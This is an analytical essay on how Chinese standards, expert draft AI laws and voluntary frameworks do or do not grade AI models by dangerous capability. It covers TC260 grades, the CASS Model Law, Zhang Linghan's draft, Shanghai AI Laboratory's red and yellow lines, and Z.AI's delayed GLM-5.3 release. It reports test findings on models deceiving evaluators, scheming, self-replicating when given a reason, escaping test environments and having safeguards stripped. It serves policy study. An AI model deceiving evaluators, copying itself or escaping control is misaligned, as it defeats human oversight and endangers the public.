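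The warning scale comes closest to grading a danger in advance. It runs from blue to red, according to how urgent an emergency is, how it is developing and how much harm it might do. Officials can issue a warning before an emergency begins, if it becomes more likely. In principle, a laboratory finding that a model can escape and replicate could count as an early sign. But the plan's standard measures after a warning include evacuating people, moving supplies into place and closing schools. Officials may also take other preventive steps, and could perhaps try to delay a model's release this way, but the plan doesn't mention it.

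Two further provisions would help with the slow start of an AI escape. If an event might develop into a major or especially major emergency, officials must report it immediately, whatever its current grade. They must also raise the level of response decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but highly dangerous. Both provisions let officials act on potential harm, which the three criteria in TC260's guide capture poorly, but they still depend on someone recognising that an event has started.

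### Use since 2025

TC260 does not appear to have revised the guide in 2026. There is also no public sign that a provider or regulator has assigned one of the four levels to a real incident. Companies may have done so privately, since under the guide they report incidents to regulators, not the public.

The best opportunity for a public test was probably OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. They also describe how an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut down anything abnormal.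 This advice closely resembles the guide's.

Zhang and colleagues don't mention an incident level in any of this. The authorities responded to what the agent might do with the access people gave it, and they would have had to wait for damage before assigning an incident grade.

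## Expert drafts of a Chinese AI law

TC260's grades have little legal force, and a general AI law could change that. A single article in it on dangerous models could give ministries the legal basis they need to set a capability threshold by departmental rule. The State Council planned in 2023 to send a draft AI law to the legislature, but China still regulates AI piece by piece.

Legal scholars have written nonbinding drafts of a Chinese AI law. In his introduction to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum of outside commentators, Graham Webster explains that such drafts sometimes feed directly into legislation and sometimes have no effect. In one case, a government office asked scholars to work on a personal information law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible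 in the law that took effect in 2021.

### The Model Law and its negative list

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023. Zhou Hui, an internet law specialist there, led the work. The English text, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), sorts AI into two classes. Providers need a permit for products and services on a "negative list" and only have to file with the authorities for everything else.

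The permit system would work as follows:

1. A new National AI Office writes the list, publishes it at least six months before the law takes effect, and updates it periodically.
2. Anyone who wants to develop or provide something on the list applies to the office. The application includes a security assessment and evidence of specialist staff, quality management and ethics review. The person in charge must be a Chinese citizen.
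3. The office checks the paperwork within 10 working days and decides within 45 days, with a possible extension of 10.
4. If technical improvements or new uses change the risk, the permit holder applies again.
5. After a major security incident or repeated smaller ones, the office can suspend the permit and later revoke it.

The Model Law's permit requirement is much stricter than the filing rules now in force. The office could stop a project before development began, and working without a permit could cost a company up to 4% of its previous year's revenue.

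TC260's practice guide lets an upgraded chatbot keep its old grade. The Model Law's duty to reapply would also close this gap by requiring a new permit when an upgrade makes a chatbot riskier, but only if the chatbot was already on the list.

Under Article 23, the office bases the list on AI's significance to economic and social development and on the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained and used it. This formula comes almost unchanged from the Data Security Law. It fits weapons uplift fairly well, since a terrorist could illegally obtain and use a model, but it fits loss of control badly, because a model could escape without anyone having attacked, altered or stolen it.

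The Model Law includes no sample list, so the office could choose almost any trigger. It could list software for hospitals, which would grade AI by use. It could list models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which would be a proxy for capability, like the EU's. Or it could list models that can help an amateur grow a pathogen, which would be a trigger based on capability itself. Article 23 refers to "products and services", but article 71 defines AI to include models, so the office would have a reasonable basis for listing a model that had no product built on it.

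Timing would limit that last option, because developers need the permit before they start work, when there is no model to test. To decide on that permit, the office would have to rely on what it could know in advance, such as the project's purpose or planned computing power. Tests for dangerous capabilities could only inform the later decision on whether the developer may provide the finished model to others.

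### Foundation models and human control

Article 43 gives special duties to all foundation model developers, regardless of what ends up on the list. They must manage security risks, set rules for companies that build on the model, and cut off those that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development.

Article 43 applies to foundation models but sets no threshold, and the Model Law doesn't define the term, so a start-up with a small model would apparently have the same duties as the developer of the most capable model in the country. The supervisory body is still an interesting proposal because it would look at research inside the company, where the first signs of a dangerous ability are likely to appear. But the article doesn't expressly give it the power to halt a project, and doesn't require it to test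 for weapons uplift or self-replication.

Article 4 states the general principle that people should always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 50 turns this into a concrete duty for providers of listed AI, who must ensure that people can intervene and take over at any time while a system runs automatically. Developers of listed AI have different duties, covering documentation, quality management and safety evaluation. The takeover rule would therefore not cover an agent that broke out of a developer's test environment before release.

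### Criticism of the list and the drafters' replies

Commentators in DigiChina's forum disagreed about which dangers the drafters had in mind. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took the articles on foundation models and human control as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on frontier risks. Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, instead praised the draft for avoiding the apocalyptic scenarios in Western open letters and treating AI as a product that companies were already selling. The text can support both readings because it lacks the list, which is its most important part.

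That omission drew the most criticism. Jason Zhou found the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high risk. Mingli Shi thought it lacked any details or criteria on the question, and warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology. Shi's criticism is slightly too strong, since article 23 does contain criteria, but they are so general that two competent officials could use them and produce completely different lists.

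Zhou Hui answers some of this in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a 2024 symposium in a Beihang University journal by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. Zhou argues that where lawmakers can't yet reach a conclusion, they should set a direction and leave room for later rules. Zhou also explains that the group deliberately avoided classifying and grading AI by risk because the technology changes so quickly that the standards for each grade might be unclear. Unclear standards would make it harder for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs.

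This is a good argument against a five-level scale with fuzzy boundaries. A company can look up whether its product is on a list, whereas it may have to argue about whether a risk is "relatively serious" or "major". But someone has to write the list first, and that requires the same judgements about danger as a grading scheme. The drafters have moved the job of making these judgements from the company to the National AI Office. For catastrophic capabilities that is probably an improvement, since a company has an interest in grading its own model low.

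The office might be difficult to create. Shi noted that several agencies still shared oversight of privacy even after lawmakers gave the CAC a coordinating role. He argued that a new AI authority would need explicit powers and that existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs. A single authority would matter most for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one sector.

Qiheng Chen thought the draft improved on the existing generative AI rules by separating companies that develop models from companies that build services on them. This separation helps with dangerous capabilities because the developer is usually the only party able to test for them properly. Chen criticized the draft for treating open-source models like any others, although the researchers who publish them may not have the resources to comply.

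The drafters moved in Chen's direction. Version 2.0 came out in April 2024, and its authors included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). As Zhou Hui describes it, people who provide AI free and open-source could have their liability reduced or waived under certain conditions. The group also cut back the filing duty:

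| Activity | Requirement in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Developing or providing AI on the negative list | Permit in advance |
| Providing other AI to more than a set number of users | Filing, with supervision afterwards |
| Providing other AI to fewer users, or only developing it | No filing |

For models not on the list, the requirements now depend only on the number of users. A company could train the most capable model in China and use it internally without filing anything, unless the National AI Office had listed models of that kind.

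*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, released by Zhou, Cao and colleagues in June 2025, keeps the negative list and describes the licensing system as "risk-calibrated". It adds protection for whistleblowers, which could help with frontier risks because employees may be the first to learn that a model has done something alarming in a test. It also calls for officials to check whether laws still suit the technology as it develops. Most of the other additions favour industry, including tax incentives for small companies and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI.

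Zhou Hui has since gone further than the list. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, Zhou cites warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Zhou wants strict criteria for using this power, to prevent abuse. A capability trigger would most obviously belong in those criteria, since a decision to suspend development has to be based on what a system might do. But Zhou proposes adding it only after a general law has passed, so it would come late even if lawmakers liked the idea.

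### "Critical AI" in the 2024 scholars' draft

A rival group published its own draft in March 2024. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, led seven drafters from six universities and a government think tank. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who include drafters of the Model Law, contrast its centralised, precautionary design with the flexible, tiered system in Zhang's draft.

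The upper tier is "critical AI". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, define it in article 50 as any of the following:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom, dignity or similar personal rights;
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use;
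- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify.

The first two entries grade AI by its use and effects. The third applies to the model itself and is the closest any of these drafts comes to the EU's category for the largest models. It uses compute and parameters, which are proxies for ability, and scale of use, which is not. In the Beihang symposium, Zhang Linghan paraphrases the entry as covering foundation models at "a certain level of capability" (一定能力级别), which suggests that the drafters chose the proxies to capture capable models.

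Whether the draft covers frontier models depends partly on how "and" is read in its list of three measures, which are computation, parameters and users. If a model must reach the required level on all three, a frontier model with a dozen users doesn't count as critical, however much computation went into it. If the authorities may weigh the measures together, a very large training run might be enough. The draft doesn't specify which reading applies, and it gives no figures for the required levels. It also probably gives parameters too much prominence, since a newer small model can outperform an older one many times its size.

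Developers and providers of critical AI would have more duties than those of ordinary AI. They would need a dedicated security team, a named person in charge and an emergency plan, and would have to assess risks at least once a year and report to the authorities. Providers would also have to register. The authorities would run random inspections and tests. If a critical system harmed someone, its provider would have to prove that it was not at fault.

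These duties do not amount to a licence. The duty to register begins when the provider receives official notice that its AI is critical, which may be long after release. The draft does require a risk assessment before any product or service reaches users, covering bias, effects on the public and on individuals, ethics review, and whether the safeguards suit the risk. An assessor could include weapons uplift under effects on the public, but the draft doesn't require a specific test for it. The CASS group's draft would let regulators block a dangerous model but doesn't define which models are dangerous, while the draft from Zhang's group comes closer to a definition but would mostly require paperwork and monitoring once a model met it.

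The drafters said they wanted to keep most of the industry out of the upper tier. Zhang Linghan argues that concentrating duties on critical AI lightens the burden on everyone else. Cheng Ying, the drafter from the government think tank, thinks uniform rules would slow a country that is still catching up, and points out that American and European rules at the time also reserved their heaviest duties for the most capable models. Cheng wants lawmakers to consider the setting, technical ability and number of users together when deciding what to regulate closely. This is a sensible way to spare small companies, but as with TC260's three factors, low scores for setting and number of users could offset a high score for ability.

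Another drafter, Zhao Jingwu, wrote with Zhou Ruijue in the same symposium that the risks of generative AI were becoming stable and easy to classify, and that new models had produced no effects far beyond what lawmakers could imagine. That view was defensible in May 2024 but is much harder to defend now that TC260's framework describes models that break out of test environments and deceive their evaluators.

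### General AI as an "application scenario"

Zhang's draft also has an article on 通用人工智能, a term that can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. Article 94 defines it as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. Article 77 requires its developers to make it safe and trustworthy through value alignment (training a system to act in line with human values) and other technical means. They must also assess its safety regularly, "based on risks and system capabilities", and report the results to the authorities.

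Article 77 covers a system because of what it can do, and its developer must examine its capabilities whether or not it has any users. The article is also more relevant to loss of control than anything in the section on critical AI. But the definition doesn't say how capable a system must be. Today's chatbots have fairly broad cognitive capabilities and work in many fields, so they would arguably qualify, as would many weaker models. If regulators instead reserved the term for systems that match people at almost everything, the duty might not apply until after a model had acquired dangerous skills in biology or hacking. The article also doesn't specify what should happen if an assessment goes badly.

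Article 77, on general AI, is in a chapter on "special application scenarios", alongside provisions on medical AI, social media bots and self-driving cars. General AI is an odd fit there because, by definition, it isn't confined to one scenario. The article departs from the draft's usual approach of sorting AI by use, but its placement shows how strongly that approach still shaped it.

### Open models and research

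Article 95 would exempt AI scientific research and "free and open-source AI", which removes much of what the other articles seem to cover. In the symposium, Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, argues that people who publish a model can't effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an open-source community that China's industry needs. Han also fears that university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments meant for companies if the law covered research. Development meant to produce something for third parties or the public would still fall under the law.

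The point about control is correct, but it equally supports checking a model for dangerous abilities before publication, and the exemption removes any duty to do so. The effect would be large in China. AI Safety in China titled a September 2026 article "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" A developer could probably keep a free, open-weight frontier model outside the whole law, including article 77. The exemption is less certain for models whose licences restrict commercial use, because they may not count as open-source.

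The two main drafts would treat the following hypothetical systems quite differently:

| System | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital chatbot built on a small model | Permit if listed; otherwise filing | Probably critical AI, because its errors can cost lives |
| Frontier model that a company uses only internally | Foundation-model duties; permit if listed | Possibly general AI; critical AI only if compute and size can outweigh the lack of users |
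| Free, open-source model that can help make a weapon | Foundation-model duties; permit if listed | Exempt |

Of the three, only the hospital chatbot clearly reaches the upper tier in Zhang's draft. Under the Model Law, the open model's developer would at least have to manage security risks and accept outside supervision, although later versions are more favorable to open source.

### The drafts of October 2026

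A new round of drafting became public in October 2026. AI Safety in China announced coverage of "expert draft AI Laws" in its October 15 brief. The next day, Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes had released version 1.0 of an expert draft.

Caixin introduces the Zhejiang draft with three everyday problems: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a language model gives a wrong answer, and how a deepfake video's victim can gather evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protects users while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures, and heavy burdens on small businesses.

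It is unclear whether the Zhejiang draft has a tier for frontier models and, if so, whether capability, compute or use would trigger it. The draft raises concerns about advance procedures, so a CASS-style permit for research and development looks unlikely. A tier like critical AI would fit better, because it would affect only a few large developers and rely mainly on registration and yearly assessments. However, none of Caixin's three problems depends on how capable a model is, since even a weak model can infringe copyright or put someone's face in a video.

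### Where official legislation stands

According to The Legal 500, the legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but no official draft has appeared. The plans since 2023 have been vaguer than the State Council's original announcement. In late 2025, AI Safety in China interpreted this as a sign that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. It also reported that Zhou Hui had admitted that Chinese jurists disagreed on whether one was needed.

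The official tone became somewhat more active in 2026. *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026), an essay in a journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, notes that China has committed to further research on an AI law and to advancing its drafting. The essay argues against basing the law on a list of risks, because lawmakers driven by anxiety tend to overlook differences in how capable systems are and where people use them. It proposes matching a system's abilities and judgement to its task. That would give capability a formal place in the law, but only in relation to a task, so a powerful model with no task yet would again be hard to classify.

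In July 2026, an editor's note to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) stated that China "intends to accelerate legislation". The two jurists interviewed, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University, still defend the existing approach of passing sector-specific rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready. Regulators have kept to that order. By late October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributed stricter enforcement to labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

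For the next three to five years, Zhi and Dai prioritize data and computing power, legal liability, international cooperation, and better rules on algorithm registration and security assessment. They mention safety "red lines" but don't tie any of them to a model's abilities. Their proposal most likely to affect frontier developers is to raise the registration and assessment rules from administrative regulations to higher-level law when the time is right. This would make the rules easier to enforce, but unless lawmakers also changed the trigger, the rules would still apply based on a service's influence on the public rather than the abilities of the model behind it.

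## Voluntary frameworks with capability thresholds

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, grades models by dangerous capability more plainly than any other Chinese document. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote the framework and released it in July 2025, then published version 2.0 a year later. A developer who follows it tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and withholds the model if the results are bad enough, whether or not anyone has built a product on it.

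The framework is an attempt to set red lines for AI. Its first version came out around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At a dialogue on the sidelines, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for such red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

### Lines and zones

A red line marks an outcome that the framework's drafters consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the areas in which version 2.0 of the framework has red lines: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The paper, which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapts the framework to open-weight models.

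The developer's tests place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | If the developer keeps control of the model | If the developer wants to publish the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Green: risk broadly acceptable | Deploy with standard measures | Publish in full, provided the risk stays acceptable even after someone strips out the safeguards |
| Yellow: tolerable with safeguards | Add safeguards and require authorisation, for example by checking users' identities and filtering what goes in and out | Release in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model online while evaluating the release of its parameters |
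| Red: unacceptable | Take extraordinary measures, such as restricting development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

The red zone applies much earlier than the grades in TC260's July draft, which can be assigned only to an application. A developer could find that a model belongs in the red zone while it is still in the laboratory. The yellow zone is harder to use for open models because most of its usual safeguards depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model. If an open model turns out to belong in the red zone after its release, the developer can't withdraw it, and others have to limit the damage.

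### When a model crosses a line

Version 1.0 of the framework judged risk by three factors: the environment where people deploy a model, the people or faults that might cause harm, and the abilities that make the harm possible. Tse and colleagues add a fourth, society's resilience, which is its capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed that resilience.

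The following hypothetical example uses Tse and colleagues' rule to assess the biological weapons risk of an open-weight model.

1. Testers look for "bottleneck" abilities, whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen. If amateurs usually fail because they can't work out why a culture died, then troubleshooting cultures is the bottleneck, and reciting a list of pathogens is not.
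2. They measure how much of that ability a well-resourced group could extract by training the model further. The model's behaviour as released matters less.
3. They consider who could use it, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. These groups help each other. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model, and an ordinary user can then download the result.
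4. They assume that the developer will have no control over where people run the model.
5. They set all this against society's defences, such as whether companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders.

Capability therefore doesn't decide the result alone. The same model could cross the threshold in a poorly defended society but not in a well-defended one. But the other factors don't reduce the weight given to capability here as they might under TC260's three-factor scale. Having few current users doesn't count in a model's favor once its developer plans to publish the parameters. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should cross a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a model available only through the developer's own interface.

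Resilience is the weakest part of the rule. An open-weight model can spread to every country, including those where nobody screens DNA orders, so the defences that matter are arguably those of the least prepared countries. Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge the factors together instead of testing each one separately, and they give no figure for how much lower the threshold for open models should be. A developer eager to release a model could probably find reasons to think society was ready for it.

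### Testing for the worst case

The filing tests reward a model that refuses dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues instead want developers to attack their own models before release by training them on harmful material, editing their parameters or altering their internal activity. Developers would then measure what the altered models can do. Ordinary questioning sets only a lower limit on how harmful a model could be if someone misused it.

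Many safeguards would probably fail such a test. Researchers have defeated "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. The gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards also widens as models get larger. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works much better, which supports TC260's advice to do so. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later, for instance by connecting it to scientific papers.

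How thoroughly a developer should test an open model depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level calls for standardised tests, and one well below it needs only simplified tests. This is a second capability scale, but because it is relative, an open model that can help someone grow a pathogen might drop into the lightest category if closed models improve quickly, without becoming any less dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases that each look acceptable, and they want developers to review the thresholds periodically.

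They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This seems questionable, since they also stress that nobody can recall an open model or monitor all its copies, and responders would need to do both to stop a self-replicating system. The red lines for loss of control in version 2.0 still apply, so a model that crossed one would belong in the red zone.

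### The laboratory's test results

Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied the framework in a series of technical reports. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) covers cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. The researchers added more complex hacking scenarios and measured how well newly released models could persuade other models. They also tested countermeasures and studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its own memory and set of tools.

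Mis-evolution can make a model's place in any system of tiers out of date. A developer assigns a zone based on tests at one point in time, and an agent that keeps adding tools may later be able to do things the tests never covered. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest after a material change in a model's tools or agent abilities, but that works only if the developer knows about the change.

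Biological and chemical risks are missing from the 2026 edition's five areas. They were in the first edition, of July 2025, which left them unresolved. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assessed the frontier models of the time in seven areas, of which the seventh was collusion between AI systems. For the other six they reported:

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
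|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Possibly yellow for most models |

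Chen, Lu and colleagues reported that no model crossed a red line. For most models, they could not rule out the yellow zone on biological and chemical risks, and they thought any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, was more definite in a lecture that December. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhang said the threat of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium".

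The 2025 results provide little evidence about current models, and they depended heavily on the design of the tests. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication that July, but the laboratory's later test, which gave agents a reason to copy themselves, produced much worse results. Both findings could be correct, since an agent may behave well until it has a reason not to. A regulator basing a tier on self-replication would therefore have to specify the test scenario as well as the score.

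If most models are already in the yellow zone for persuasion, a state that copied the zones would have to either impose extra safeguards on most of the industry or change the threshold.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tracks models over time. It initially covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, presents it as the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

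The platform gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score, based on existing benchmarks, and combines them into a Risk Index for each domain. In biology, one capability test measures how well models find faults in laboratory protocols, while the safety tests measure how often they refuse harmful questions. For loss of control, Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

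The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index had risen by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. Safeguards were often poor. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

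The Risk Index counts a model's safeguards against its capabilities, so a model with a dangerous capability can still have a low index. The GPT and Claude families had low indices in all four domains, although a Claude model was one of two that beat experts on a test about cloning DNA. This approach is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because people normally use it with its safeguards in place. But the index could be badly misleading for an open-weight model, because an attacker may remove the safeguards. Concordia AI found that open and closed models had broadly similar safety levels, but only the closed models' developers could be confident of keeping those levels after release.

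Concordia AI found in its report on the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. This may be because refusals are easier to train. A developer can write thousands of dangerous questions and reward the model for declining them, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is being honest about itself.

Version 2.0 of the platform came out on July 19, 2026. Concordia AI announced in an August headline that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold", but the headline does not name the models or the threshold. The increase looks much sharper than the rises of 17% to 50% in 2025, though some of it could come from changes to the tests between versions. If the threshold is a level of the Risk Index, a model could cross it by becoming more capable or by refusing less, and it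 would resemble a capability trigger only when the cause was greater capability.

### What Chinese companies have promised

The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, has organised several rounds of safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed another set of commitments, this one on agents, according to Concordia AI.

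No company seems to have published capability thresholds as a result. Around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, developers made international commitments that included publishing thresholds for severe risks. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments in 2025, although compliance was uneven worldwide. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company.

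Z.AI has since come closest. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Z.AI had shared more about how it assesses risk, but judged that companies' disclosures still fell short and gave too little attention to key categories of risk. Eleven months later, Z.AI staff helped write the open-weight framework, which adopts the red and yellow lines from version 2.0. Z.AI had also released GLM-5.3 in stages that summer, after citing dual-use risks.

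But the open-weight framework makes recommendations to developers in general, and Tse and colleagues set no numerical thresholds in it. Z.AI helped describe what a careful developer would do, but that does not commit it to doing the same. A commitment would specify which test results would make Z.AI withhold one of its own models, so that outsiders could check whether it had kept its word.

### The route into official standards

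The framework assigns models to zones based largely on capability, but it imposes no binding duty. A developer whose model lands in the red zone can publish it anyway, and neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI can fine the company or order a delay. To turn the zones into a state tier, a regulator would have to adopt them, decide who runs the tests, and attach obligations to the results.

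TC260 offers the most direct route. On March 20, 2026, it announced a new working group on AI safety, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and co-wrote its first technical report. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The vice-chairs come from state bodies, including the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

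The group's chair is the person best placed to bring capability thresholds into a national standard, but TC260 has so far given the group other work. Its priorities for 2026, published that April, begin with the classification and grading of AI applications, the subject of the July draft. The rest are organisations' safety maturity, human-like AI services, agents, guardrails and data protection. None of these headings refers to a model's dangerous capabilities.

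That could change when TC260 revises its list of planned AI safety standards. The existing list, from January 2025, predates versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the governance framework. Concordia AI suggested in the spring that a new list might be among WG9's first priorities. A planned standard on testing for weapons uplift or self-replication would be a much stronger sign of official interest than Zhou's appointment.

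Official testers have also started to include frontier risks in their tests. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which now covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the academy's first results for the year dealt with agents on phones and other devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. It has also tended to publish results without naming the models, so the results are of little use to anyone deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

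Another state-led benchmark seems to cover more ordinary risks. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had begun work on it to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

Legal scholars have suggested two other ways to bring capability into official rules. An outline for version 4.0 of the Model Law would have developers of foundation models monitor and assess risks that could lead to catastrophe through loss of control. The outline extends these duties to agents but contains no threshold.

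The other proposal does have tiers. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University want China to create a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, bringing together regulators, industry and safety experts. As Concordia AI summarises their paper, they would sort models by capability and by how far they might spread:

| Tier | Models it would cover |
|---|---|
| Limited dissemination risk | Low capability, or restricted distribution |
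| Medium dissemination risk | Possible dual use, with controllable distribution |
| High dissemination risk | High capability that would pose a serious threat in malicious hands |

With official backing, this would come closer to a state capability tier than anything TC260 has drafted. The tier boundaries need work, since a very capable model that its developer keeps private fits both the lowest and highest tiers. The scholars don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. That is a good reason to set up the centre early, because it would have to assess a model before its developer published it.

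## Restrictions on strong models that use no tier

Liao and Zhang's capability tiers are only a proposal, but Chinese developers have already restricted some strong models without them. In the second half of 2026, Z.AI held back a model because it was good at hacking, and Moonshot curbed offensive cyber uses of its Kimi models. The CAC warned about loss of control and biological risk, and two ministries drafted export controls that depend partly on a model's abilities. None of these steps assigned a model to a risk grade.

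| Development in 2026 | Who decided | Legal basis | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release of GLM-5.3, August | Z.AI | None; the company's own choice | Yes, of hacking ability |
| Warning on loss of control and biological risk, reported September 10 | CAC | None needed for a warning | None known |
| Draft export controls, October 16 | Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology | Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade | Thresholds for size, rank and agents' performance, but no test of danger |
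| Curbs on offensive cyber use of Kimi, reported October 29 | Moonshot | None known | None known |

### The CAC's warning

On September 10, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had warned of loss of control and AI-enabled biological risk. There is no public sign that an order to a developer, a testing requirement or a delayed launch followed. The warning may have been part of preparations for version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published four days later under the CAC's guidance.

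Other senior figures made similar statements. Xinhua reported that Wang Jingtao, the CAC deputy director who chairs TC260, told a cybersecurity forum that month that AI-driven attacks had become a key variable in national cybersecurity. In July, Xi Jinping had used the term "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech describes this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

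These statements don't restrict anyone, but they could change what lower-ranking officials feel able to do. A CAC official who wants to question a developer about hacking or pathogens can now cite the regulator's own leaders.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi

The clearest case of a Chinese model being held back for its abilities was a company's decision. On August 14, Z.AI warned that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.AI used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It carried out the evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

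Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The decision worked much like a capability trigger, since Z.AI acted on what the model could do before outsiders could download it. But Z.AI doesn't seem to have announced a score that would have extended the delay or cancelled the release. It also fixed the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that the tests were meant to improve the safeguards, not to decide whether to publish the model.

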